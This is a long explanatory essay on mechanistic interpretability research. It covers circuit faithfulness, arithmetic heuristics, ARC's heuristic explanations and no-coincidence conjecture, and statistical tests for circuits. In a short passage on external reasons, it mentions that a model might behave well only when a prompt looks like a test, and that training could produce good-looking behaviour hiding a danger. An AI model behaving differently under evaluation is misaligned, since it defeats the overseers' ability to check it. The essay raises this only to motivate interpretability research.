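These results make it less clear that the fifty wordings of a yes/no question share one mechanism. A researcher may instead find several partly overlapping mechanisms, each covering some of the wordings. In that case, a circuit for one group of wordings will leave much of the behaviour on the others unexplained.

Rai and colleagues tried to separate such groups automatically by clustering prompts that seemed to use similar connections. In the 7 pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other, the clusters mostly separated the two variants. In the other pairs, circuits found from the clusters were not consistently more distinct from each other than circuits found from random groups. So the method detects clear differences in mechanism but not subtle ones.

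### Mechanism without a short law

Addition is an example of a behaviour made of many narrow rules. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". Some features respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favour answers that end in 5. Others respond to the rough size of the numbers and favour answers around 92. Together they favour 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. This account is only approximate, because suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91 rather than 92, which would have had the last digit of 6 + 6.

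Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had described the same pattern in 2024 after studying individual neurons, and called it a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a narrow rule that makes certain answers more likely, and the model produces the right answer because enough of these rules favour it.

The rule of addition is a short law that predicts the model's answers whenever they are correct. But it doesn't describe how the model arrives at them, and it can't predict which sums the model will get wrong. The heuristics might, but there are a lot of them. For sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Ameisen and colleagues counted 2,931 prominent features in the 18-layer model. By a crude count, a list of these features is shorter than a table of all 10,000 answers but far longer than the rule of addition. Each heuristic covers many cases, unlike the entries in the table that the clerk filled in by tossing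 a coin. For example, the heuristic for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 applies to 100 of the 10,000 sums.

Ameisen and colleagues accept that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. They discuss work by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, who found that models represent numbers partly by size and partly by patterns that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. Keeping only these parts of the activations preserved much of the models' performance. The many rules about last digits might then be instances of a single pattern that repeats every 10.

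Transcoders can also make a behaviour look more fragmented than it is. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Features seemed to become narrower as the transcoder grew. A list of heuristics may therefore be long partly because of the method, although the experiments on addition show that at least some of the separate paths are real.

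Later work has found similar combinations of mechanisms in other behaviours. When Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether 18 + 5 = 23, they again found no clear evidence that it computed the sum first. The model used features for numbers five apart and checked whether that difference matched the 5 in the question. Rai and colleagues cite studies in which models recall facts by adding up several independent contributions, and make mistakes closing brackets because faulty mechanisms outweigh sound ones.

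If the missing 0.4 in the yes/no example consists of dozens of effects like these, each is an ordinary mechanism that a researcher could find and test, but adding them to the circuit would make the explanation longer for smaller and smaller gains. One of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, for a prompt about an acronym, illustrates these diminishing gains. Its completeness was 0.58 with 27 nodes, 0.70 with 55, 0.83 with 137 and 0.87 with 236.

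## May the unexplained part be presumed random?

A researcher whose circuit accounts for 0.6 of the logit gap can keep adding small effects to it, or can treat everything without a known pattern as if it were random and test the resulting prediction. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Hilton works, has built a research programme on the second approach. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines a heuristic explanation as a best guess that assumes no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out.

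For example, if we treat the digits of π as random, we can estimate that a tenth of them are zeros without proving it. We would have to change that estimate if we found a pattern that favoured zeros, whereas a proof can't be overturned in this way.

Presuming that the unexplained part is random is only a default for estimating a quantity when nobody knows of a relevant pattern. It doesn't imply chance, since everything in a forward pass is fixed under controlled conditions, just as the digits of π are.

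### Why not prove it?

ARC supported work on "compact proofs" by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of several numbers, and then proved lower bounds on its accuracy. The proofs ranged from a check of every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy, to a trivial proof that the accuracy is at least 0%. Between these extremes, proofs that used more of the network's structure gave better bounds for their length, so a short proof with a good bound was a sign of understanding. But even the best bounds became looser as the proofs got shorter.

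ARC blames the errors that a short proof leaves uncalculated. A proof has to allow for the worst combination of these errors, even if they have nothing to do with why the network works. Suppose the circuit in the yes/no example contributes 0.6 to the gap, and the rest of the network contributes 400 small effects, each either +0.01 or −0.01. A proof that doesn't calculate each effect has to allow for all of them having the same sign, so it can only show that the gap is between −3.4 and 4.6, which doesn't establish that the model favours "yes".

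If the signs are unrelated, most of the effects cancel out, and their total is typically about 0.2 in either direction (0.01 × √400). The heuristic estimate of the gap is then 0.6, give or take 0.2. The real gap is 1, which is 0.4 above the estimate. With 400 unrelated effects, a discrepancy at least this large would occur about one time in twenty, so it is weak evidence of a pattern. With only 100 effects of the same size, it would occur less than once in 10,000 cases, and the researcher would have good reason to look for something that makes the effects tend to have the same sign.

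Interpretability researchers already reason like this. If one neuron in an image network detects curves and feeds strongly into another, they infer that the second neuron responds to curves too. A proof would have to rule out an "anti-curve" neuron that cancels the signal. Researchers usually assume no such neuron exists unless somebody has found one.

In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Wu (2024) applied the method to the transformer from the compact-proofs work, approximating the errors instead of bounding them. According to ARC, the estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds were, but they come with no guarantee. Engineers who blamed unpredictable processor timing for varying answers at temperature 0 had also assumed a lack of structure, and they were wrong. ARC's assumption is safer because it produces a number that people can check, and a large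 error is a reason to look for structure.

### Counting the surprise

ARC scores explanations with a method it calls surprise accounting:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise left given the explanation}$$

Both terms are in bits, where one bit is the surprise of calling a fair coin toss correctly. The first term counts the arbitrary details that the explanation has to specify. The second measures how improbable the result still is if we accept the explanation.

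Suppose a coin lands heads 1,000 times in a row. If the coin is fair, the result carries 1,000 bits of surprise. If the coin has two heads, the result carries none, and the only information needed is that the coin has two heads. Stating that takes about 10 bits if one coin in a thousand has two heads, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. The explanation therefore cuts the total from 1,000 bits to about 10.

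For 1,000 sampled answers from the example model, stating that 73% are "yes" takes about 7 bits, since there are about 100 whole percentages to choose from. It reduces the bits needed to record the answers themselves from the original 1,000 to about 840. Listing the seeds would take far more bits unless a short rule generated them, so the best explanation gives the percentage and treats the order of the answers as random.

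ARC's own example is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs, which seems to output "true" whatever the inputs are. There are 256 possible combinations of inputs, so without an explanation this is 256 bits of surprise. ARC then adds one observation at a time:

| Explanation so far | Bits to state it | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
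| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs "true" for three of the four combinations of its two inputs, so the first observation removes more than half of the surprise. The last observation shows that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other. One of them is therefore always true, so joining them with an OR always gives "true". The pattern of NOT gates hardly improves the total, but the full explanation depends on it. Someone who stopped looking when the gains became small would have missed that explanation.

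ARC built this circuit by choosing one half at random and copying it in negated form, so there is no reason to expect an explanation shorter than 23 bits. More generally, ARC suggests that the search for an explanation can stop when the total surprise matches the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. In a neural network, the selection comes from training. The number of bits of selection is hard to determine, but it can't exceed the size of the weights.

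By this standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation if nothing shorter exists. Listing the 1,000 entries that the clerk chose by tossing a coin takes 1,000 bits and removes 1,000 bits of surprise. The list makes the total description no shorter, but that isn't because anyone has overlooked a shorter explanation.

### Does every outrageous coincidence have a reason?

A bad miss is useful only if a researcher could find some structure behind it. ARC is confident that such structure exists because of the no-coincidence principle, Gowers's proposal that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics have reasons. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π, mathematicians would expect an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof. The principle resembles Peirce's remark about the coin, but applies to facts that could not have been otherwise. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation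 for one real case, Chebyshev's bias, in which primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit takes 3n bits and outputs 3n bits. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

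To see how surprising P is, treat the circuit as a random shuffle of all strings of 3n bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, because the other 2n bits can be anything. Each has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. If these events are roughly independent, the probability that none of them happens is

$$\left(1 - 2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^{n}}$$

The approximation replaces $1 - 2^{-n}$ with $e^{-2^{-n}}$, and multiplying the exponents then gives $-2^n$. At n = 5, there are 1,024 such inputs, each with a probability of 1/32, so we would expect 32 of them to give an output ending in five zeros. The probability that none does is about $e^{-32}$, or 1.3 in 10¹⁴. (Without the approximation, it is about 0.8 in 10¹⁴.)

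A small probability isn't enough to make P an outrageous coincidence, because there are so many circuits. ARC suggests n² layers of n gates as a typical design. At n = 5, this allows more than 10⁷⁰⁰ circuits, so a great many would have P by luck. At n = 20, it allows about 10⁵⁶⁰⁰⁰ circuits, but the probability of P is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰, so by this estimate none should have P by luck. Some circuits of that size still have P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones.

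The conjecture is that there is a verifier, a program that reads a circuit and a piece of advice about it and accepts or rejects. Its running time and the advice's length must grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. For every circuit with P, some advice must make the verifier accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice may do so.

Without the 99% clause, a verifier that accepted everything would pass. Requiring 100% would be too strict, because the conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. If NP = coNP were true, every logic puzzle with no solution would have a short proof that it has none. The 99% requirement lets the verifier accept a good reason that turns out to be misleading. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. For each setting of the unchanged bits, on average only one of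 the relevant inputs gives an output ending in n zeros. Since the scrambling is the same for every setting, P has a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. Advice that mentions the unchanged bits makes P unsurprising, so the verifier should accept it, even though most such circuits lack P.

ARC first considered circuits that output 1 for every input. That version was too easy, because a verifier could try a few random inputs and accept if the output was always 1, without any explanation. With P, an input that breaks the pattern may be too rare to find by sampling.

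### What if the conjecture is false?

If the conjecture is false, then for every verifier that rejects nearly all random circuits, there is a circuit that has P but that the verifier won't accept, whatever short advice it is given. P would be far too improbable to be luck, but the verifier could not check any reason why the circuit has it.

ARC writes that it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction, if the conjecture turned out to be false. A trained network is also surprising, since it predicts its training data far better than a random network would, and ARC infers that the weights must contain a reason. A false conjecture wouldn't show that any particular network was inexplicable, but a researcher whose estimate was far off could no longer assume that there was a compact reason to find.

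Even if the conjecture is true, the verifier might accept advice that doesn't describe the circuit's structure in any natural way. ARC acknowledges this, and expects that such a technicality is more likely to make the conjecture true than false. It also suspects that, if true, the conjecture can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has P by luck.

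Sceptics can accept that many surprising systems have explanations, because many systems are compressible, without accepting that all of them do. The Hadamard conjecture is a possible exception to the principle. It says that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s of that size in which any two different rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians have widely expected this to be true without having a simple heuristic reason for it. Either the reason is still undiscovered or the principle has an exception, and we can't tell which from the failure to find a reason.

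### Competing with sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted a more practical goal. Its *Competing with sampling* sets out the matching sampling principle. It holds that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the network's weights, that lets a "mechanistic" estimator predict the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. An explanation that merely stated the average would meet this requirement, so the full version requires the estimator to answer a random selection of questions about the network.

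A mechanistic estimator never extrapolates from tested inputs to untested ones. Suppose a network takes 20 bits, a rough argument gives an estimated average output of 0, and 100 test inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. Without further explanation, a mechanistic estimator would revise the estimate only for the tested inputs and return 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. Even if the network always outputs 1, the estimator would need an explanation of why in order to return 1. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is less precise than the conjecture about circuits.

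The principle also allows for chance in a deterministic system. ARC imagines a circuit with 100 input bits that should output 1 half the time but does so only 49% of the time. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the difference, which looks far too large to be luck given 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. It could arise because different gates reuse the same inputs, which creates correlations, or because only the first 10 bits matter. If only those bits matter, the circuit has just 1,024 distinct cases, and 49% means about 502 ones instead of 512. The typical deviation for 1,024 coin tosses is 16, so a shortfall of 10 can be put down to chance. An explanation of the circuit should still include the fact that only 10 bits matter, and the estimator can find the 49% by checking the cases. ARC calls this chance deviation the circuit's "unexplainable randomness".

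### How small a network can anyone explain?

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters (weights). ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and only has to identify the smaller of two numbers. Its answer depends on whether one number times a coefficient exceeds the other number times a second coefficient. The coefficients' values depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four regions they can't cause a mistake, and in the other two they are equal to within about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the four safe regions, and 22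 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of selection done by training, and considers the network fully understood.

A network with 32 parameters takes three numbers as input and gives the right answer 98.5% of the time. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by exploiting approximate symmetries. It believes it "more-or-less" understands this network, though it is less sure.

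The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out approximately what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, while others track the largest with one particular number left out. Using this idea, ARC designed a 22-neuron network by hand that reached 99%. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and the small errors in the approximations build up. Checking every region, as with the smallest network, would take far too many bits, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list.

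ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling can. Some have since described more of its neurons, in one case with a formula that closely fits the activations of four of them. But a formula fitted to observed activations doesn't meet the challenge until somebody derives it from the weights and uses it to estimate the accuracy.

### Networks with random weights

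ARC had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) deals with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks of neurons without attention. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how averages, correlations and more complicated statistics change from layer to layer, without ever running the network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions outperformed sampling at amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. Some matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation.

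Random weights are the most favourable case for presuming randomness, because training hasn't put any structure into them. Even then, the method breaks down as networks get deeper. In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find improvements. Contestants had to estimate the average outputs of random MLPs within a fixed computing budget, using any method. ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would use no sampling.

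In the first main phase, which used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second phase, which closed to submissions in October, the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make methods like ARC's more competitive. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a summary of contestants' reports, describes a mechanistic method that cut the error of one of ARC's methods by 77% but still had about eight times the error of a method that ran the network on carefully chosen inputs.

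These results show that presuming randomness gets difficult after many layers, even when the weights really are random. They don't refute the matching sampling principle, which compares mechanistic estimates with plain random sampling, because the winning methods chose their inputs cleverly and often used the weights as well.

Trained networks are even harder, because training can make particular high-order correlations important, and a method that presumes randomness would ignore them. The estimator would need advice about which correlations to track. According to a later overview of ARC's research, which gives one researcher's view, the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of turning structure into advice.

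### Reasons that lie outside the network

Some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. GPT-2, an early language model, predicts "Obama" after "Barack", and the full reason involves an American election. An explanation of the network has to take this regularity in the training text as given. Similarly, part of the missing 0.4 might exist because questions of that kind were usually followed by "yes" in the training text.

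An explanation is useless if it can take too much as given. For example, someone could accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a regularity learned from text, when the model might behave well only if the prompt looks like a test.

Demanding too much explanation causes a different problem, which is that the explanation may describe the world better than it describes the network. Suppose a network has learned separately that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. The theory of gravity would cover both facts more briefly, but the network doesn't use it. A search for the explanation with the lowest total surprise might therefore arrive at Newton's physics. A related problem arises when a network runs computer code, because its success then depends partly on software outside it.

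The overview of ARC's research proposes learning about the world from samples and reserving mechanistic analysis for the model. It argues that training selects weights that produce good-looking behaviour, which might hide a danger, whereas nothing has selected the facts of nature to mislead anyone. This division seems sensible, but a network's weights mix facts about the world with ways of using them, and nobody has shown how to separate the two in general.

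Another difficulty is that a reason can exist but be impossible to find. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble code so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that have the same length and always give the same outputs. If somebody scrambled a network's weights like this, researchers might never find the reason for its behaviour. ARC hopes to avoid the problem by watching training and recording structure as it forms.

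In *Returning to ARC*, the group's executive director thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but less than 50% likely that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. The director also gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before highly capable AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### Do people have to understand the explanation?

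ARC doesn't require its explanations to make sense to anyone, because it thinks it's unsafe to assume that people will be able to understand every structure that matters for safety. An explanation might be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible, provided that a program can use it to make estimates.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard. They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise, meaning when they use regularities in the training data to handle new cases. They call this the principle of explanatory optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true. The principle doesn't cover memorised answers, so a network could contain something like the clerk's table without contradicting it.

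ARC could be right even if explanatory optimism is false. In that case, a program could use the reason for the missing 0.4 to predict the gap for new wordings of the question, but no person could follow that reason. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that what people can understand depends partly on the concepts they already have, and Ayonrinde has proposed teaching people concepts taken from machines. People might therefore come to understand some explanations that they can't follow today.

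People can't safely presume that a pattern is absent just because they can't understand it. If the 400 small effects tend to have the same sign, an estimate that treats their signs as unrelated will be wrong, no matter how obscure the reason is.

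## How can noise be told from undiscovered structure?

If an estimate treats the unexplained part of a behaviour as random and turns out badly wrong, researchers know they have missed a pattern but not where to look for it. A series of experiments can narrow the search, and the sampler is a sensible place to start because its noise is the easiest to control.

### Repeat the run, then split the variance

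The simplest experiment is to run the same prompt again with the same seed and the same arithmetic. If the example model always answers "no" with a seed of 5 and "yes" with a seed of 7, the random draws account for the whole difference between runs. If the answers vary even with the same seed, something else has changed, such as the batch size or the model behind the service, and an engineer should find the cause before anyone studies the network.

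To compare prompts, a tester can run each of them several times with different seeds and split the variance of the results. Let $Y$ be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p$ be a prompt's probability of failure. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = E[p(1-p)] + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where $E$ is the average over prompts. $E[p(1-p)]$ is the variance within prompts, which comes from the draws. $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance between prompts, which comes from the forward passes.

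Suppose a model fails in 1% of runs overall. The total variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, but it can divide up in very different ways:

| Source of the failures | Variance within prompts | Variance between prompts | Probability that a prompt that failed once fails again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 0.0099 | 0 | 1% |
| One prompt in 50 fails half the time | 0.0050 | 0.0049 | 50% |
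| One prompt in 100 always fails | 0 | 0.0099 | 100% |

A tester who runs each prompt only once can't tell these cases apart, even with a million prompts, because 1% of runs fail in every case. Running each prompt twice is enough. Out of 1,000 prompts, about 10 will fail both times if one prompt in 100 always fails, but the expected number is 0.1 if every prompt fails 1% of the time. Rerunning only the prompts that failed takes fewer runs. It takes about 100 runs on average to find a failure, and rerunning that prompt once or twice will usually show whether it nearly always fails or hardly ever does.

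Two runs per prompt are enough to estimate how much the failure rates vary, but not how they are distributed. Suppose one prompt in 200 always fails and all the others fail once in 200 runs. As in the middle row of the table, the overall failure rate is about 1%, and a prompt that failed once has about a 50% chance of failing again. A third run can distinguish the two cases, because a prompt that has failed twice will fail again half the time in the middle row but over 99% of the time in this example.

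The observed failure rates also exaggerate the differences between prompts. If every prompt fails 1% of the time and a tester runs each one ten times, some prompts will fail once and most won't fail at all. The variance of a single run is 0.0099, and the variance of the observed rates is a tenth of that, so a tenth of the total variance seems to lie between prompts when none of it does. The tester has to subtract this amount from the observed variance between prompts.

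The study that asked ChatGPT about 719 business hypotheses ten times each allows a rough split of this kind. Even if every hypothesis with mixed answers had received five right and five wrong, more than three quarters of the variance in correctness would lie between hypotheses, so random sampling does not explain most of ChatGPT's errors.

If all the variance lies within prompts, nothing about a prompt can help predict which runs will fail, although the 1% rate still comes from the forward passes. If some of it lies between prompts, the network fails more often on some prompts than on others, and a researcher can look for the reason. There may be no short explanation, since the failing prompts could have as little in common as the "no" entries in the clerk's table. The split also depends on the temperature. At temperature 0, every $p$ is 0 or 1, so all the variance lies between prompts.

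### Predict the remainder from the prompt

The draws don't affect the 0.4 of the logit gap that the circuit leaves out. To test whether this remainder follows a pattern, a researcher could measure it on fifty wordings of the question and try to predict it from properties of the wording, such as its length. If a formula predicts the remainder on wordings that the researcher didn't use to fit it, the remainder has structure. Researchers used this method to find that a linear formula can predict about half of the variation in autoencoder errors.

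The new wordings are essential because a researcher who checks enough irrelevant properties will find some that look relevant by luck. Another safeguard is to shuffle the remainders, so that each is paired with the wrong wording, and fit the formula again. If the formula fits the shuffled data equally well, its fit to the real data is not evidence of structure.

A formula's failure to predict the remainder is much weaker evidence that the remainder is noise. Suppose the remainder is 0.8 when a wording has exactly one of two properties, containing a date or being phrased negatively, and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the remainder averages 0.4 whether or not the wording contains a date, and whether it is phrased negatively or positively. A linear formula based on the two properties would explain none of the variation, even though together they determine the remainder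 exactly.

### Swap the remainder between prompts

An experiment can detect such a pattern even if no one has guessed it. The researcher runs the model on one wording but replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from another wording. In the example, one wording has a remainder of 0 and another has a remainder of 0.8. If the contributions add up, giving the first wording the second's activations outside the circuit would raise the gap from 0.6 to 1.4 and the probability of "yes" from 65% to 80%. Such a shift would show that the remainder carries information that distinguishes the two wordings.

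If the remainder were 0.4 for every wording, the swap would change nothing. Removing the remainder would still lower the gap, but it would be a general lean towards "yes" rather than a response to the wording.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used swaps like this in an early set of statistical tests for circuits. One of their tasks gives GPT-2 small a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", which the model should complete with a number above 73. To remove the information that matters, they replaced activations with those the model produces when the starting year in the same sentence is 1901.

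They then asked whether the rest of the network still carried information about the task after they had knocked out the circuit. If the circuit performs all the computation for the task, the rest of the network's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the intact model's score on it. They shuffled how the scores were paired and checked whether the real pairing showed a stronger relationship than the shuffled ones.

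Shi and colleagues tested whether circuits left out information relevant to their tasks. Two circuits that other researchers had built into small networks passed. One of the four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models also passed. It continues repeated text, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The circuits for comparing years, identifying the indirect object of a sentence and completing Python documentation failed, so they left out relevant information. Passing is less conclusive than failing, because a test can miss a weak relationship, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often theirs would.

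The choice of replacement activations can also distort the results. For the year and indirect-object tasks, swapping activations throughout the model did less damage than swapping them only in the circuit, which is hard to interpret if damage measures how much of the mechanism was removed. This pattern disappeared when the researchers set the activations to zero instead. An effect that appears with only one kind of replacement may therefore come from the replacement itself.

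### Compare with random circuits and untrained networks

A faithfulness score of 0.6 would be unimpressive if most random circuits of the same size also scored 0.6. Shi and colleagues therefore compared each discovered circuit with 100 random ones at each of several sizes. The scores of the year and indirect-object circuits were not due to chance, since both circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the full model.

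A circuit can outperform random circuits and still contain unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the year circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. None of the four discovered circuits matched its model closely enough to pass the team's strictest performance test, which requires the circuit and the model to outperform each other about equally often.

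Methods that look for features need a different baseline, an untrained network. Its weights are random, so nothing a method finds there was learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to trained and untrained networks. They gave the resulting features automated interpretability scores, which typically measure how well a description written by a language model predicts when a feature is active. In many settings, features from the untrained networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

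The activations of an untrained network still depend on which tokens are in the text, so a feature could be easy to describe just because it responds reliably to a single word. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract features are and routinely comparing them with features from randomised networks.

In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for autoencoders, those from a trained model scored only slightly higher than those from an untrained model on automated interpretability, but much higher on most measures that test features against known labels. One such measure tests whether a few features are enough to identify a property of the text. The untrained model scored higher on one measure, but that comparison may be misleading because simple probes could extract much less from its activations. Researchers can therefore use an untrained network to check the measure as well as the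 features, since a high score is evidence of learned structure only if an untrained network scores much lower.

### Is the explanation itself noise?

The circuit can be in doubt as well as the remainder, because researchers find circuits from a limited set of prompts, and a different set might have given them a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change in GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with a billion parameters.

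Méloux and colleagues first calculated the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. An exactly calculated effect is fixed for a given prompt, although they describe a connection's effect as a random variable. All of this variation therefore lies between prompts, and it may itself be structure. With a popular fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average effect, and the extra variation is error.

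Averaging over many prompts reduces the effect of both noise and undiscovered structure on the result. If the standard deviation across prompts is half the average, the average over 100 prompts has a typical error of 5%. But a circuit search then has to decide which connections to keep, and a small error can move a connection near the cutoff to the other side of it.

To see how much this matters, Méloux and colleagues made 100 new sets of prompts for each task by drawing from the original set with replacement, a method called bootstrapping. Each new set leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats some others. They searched for a circuit in each set and compared the results using the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561, which for two circuits of 100 connections each would mean sharing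 about 72. It was about 0.8 when they generated new sets of prompts or reworded the existing ones instead of resampling.

One tentative proposal is to call a circuit stable only if its average index under bootstrapping is above 0.8. This measure weights every connection equally, so it can't rule out a stable core surrounded by connections that vary between resamples.

Changing the search settings could affect the resulting circuit much more than changing the prompts. On the year task in one Llama model, six of seven combinations of settings gave circuits that disagreed with the model on 19% or 20% of prompts. One of these six had an index of only 0.086 with the reference circuit, so two circuits with almost no connections in common matched the model about equally well. The indirect-object task gave a similarly low index, 0.071, but every circuit there disagreed with the model on at least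 69% of prompts. Those circuits hardly work, so their differences are weak evidence about the model's mechanism.

Unstable results do not prove that several circuits explain a behaviour equally well because, as Méloux and colleagues point out, more prompts or better approximations might make the results converge. But *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, an earlier paper from the same group, found cases in which more data could not help. It studied networks small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

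Many different circuits in this network reproduced its behaviour without errors, and each had several consistent interpretations. The researchers also tested two candidate algorithms by changing the network's internal states and checking that the output changed as it should under each algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in several different places in the network. The usual tests therefore can't always single out one explanation, even with complete data. They may be enough for a researcher who only wants to predict or control the network, but finding out which algorithm it uses requires stricter tests.

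Two explanations can also look more different than they are. In November 2026, Li compared attribution graphs from autoencoders trained from different random starting values. The language model was the same throughout, so any differences between the graphs had to come from the autoencoders. Matching each feature with at most one feature from another run reproduced only 22% of a graph, measured by the squared size of its connections. Allowing each feature to match a combination of features raised this to 57%.

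The agreement was better for the features that the first autoencoder had selected as active. Combinations of the other autoencoder's features reproduced 85% of that part of the graph, but only 47% when Li used just the features it had selected. Most of the loss came from features just below the selection cutoff. Restoring the tenth of the unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. So the two autoencoders had found much of the same structure, but the cutoff excluded different parts of it in each. Li tested this on only one small model.

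### What the tests cannot rule out

A remainder can pass all these tests and still follow a rule, because each test detects only particular kinds of pattern. Over a full cycle, the toy generator produces every number from 0 to 15 exactly once, so a test that counts how often each number appears would not detect the rule. But checking whether the numbers are even or odd would show that they alternate (6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5).

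Good generators don't have such weaknesses. Cryptographers design theirs so that no feasible test can distinguish the output from coin tosses, yet anyone with the seed can reproduce all of it. Numbers that pass every feasible test can therefore still come from a short program and a seed. This hardly matters for a sampler, since an engineer can read the code and rerun it with the same seed, but it matters more when nobody knows how the numbers were produced.

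Some of the most widely used numbers in cryptography looked arbitrary. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, the mathematical objects behind many digital signatures. Each curve depended on a published 160-bit number called a seed. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had picked them to give the curves a secret weakness. The best available story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made them by scrambling a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

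In October 2026, Anthropic announced that an internal version of Claude had found the source of the seeds in under half an hour. They came from drand48, an ordinary generator that works like the toy generator but keeps remainders after dividing by 2⁴⁸. According to Valsorda's *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026), somebody started drand48 from the computer's clock and tried each run of 20 bytes until one gave a suitable curve. For the curve P-256, the clock was at 16 August 1997, and the 1,842nd attempt became the standard. Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, rewrote the procedure independently to check it.

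These seeds would have failed at least one test. Antipov (2026) reports in *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ*, a Russian news report, that Claude first noticed a pattern in their bits, then reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran it backwards to the starting time. People had failed to explain the numbers for more than 25 years, even though they contained a discoverable pattern. A strong cryptographic generator would have left no such pattern, although someone who guessed the procedure could still have tried all 63 million seconds of 1997 and 1998 as starting times.

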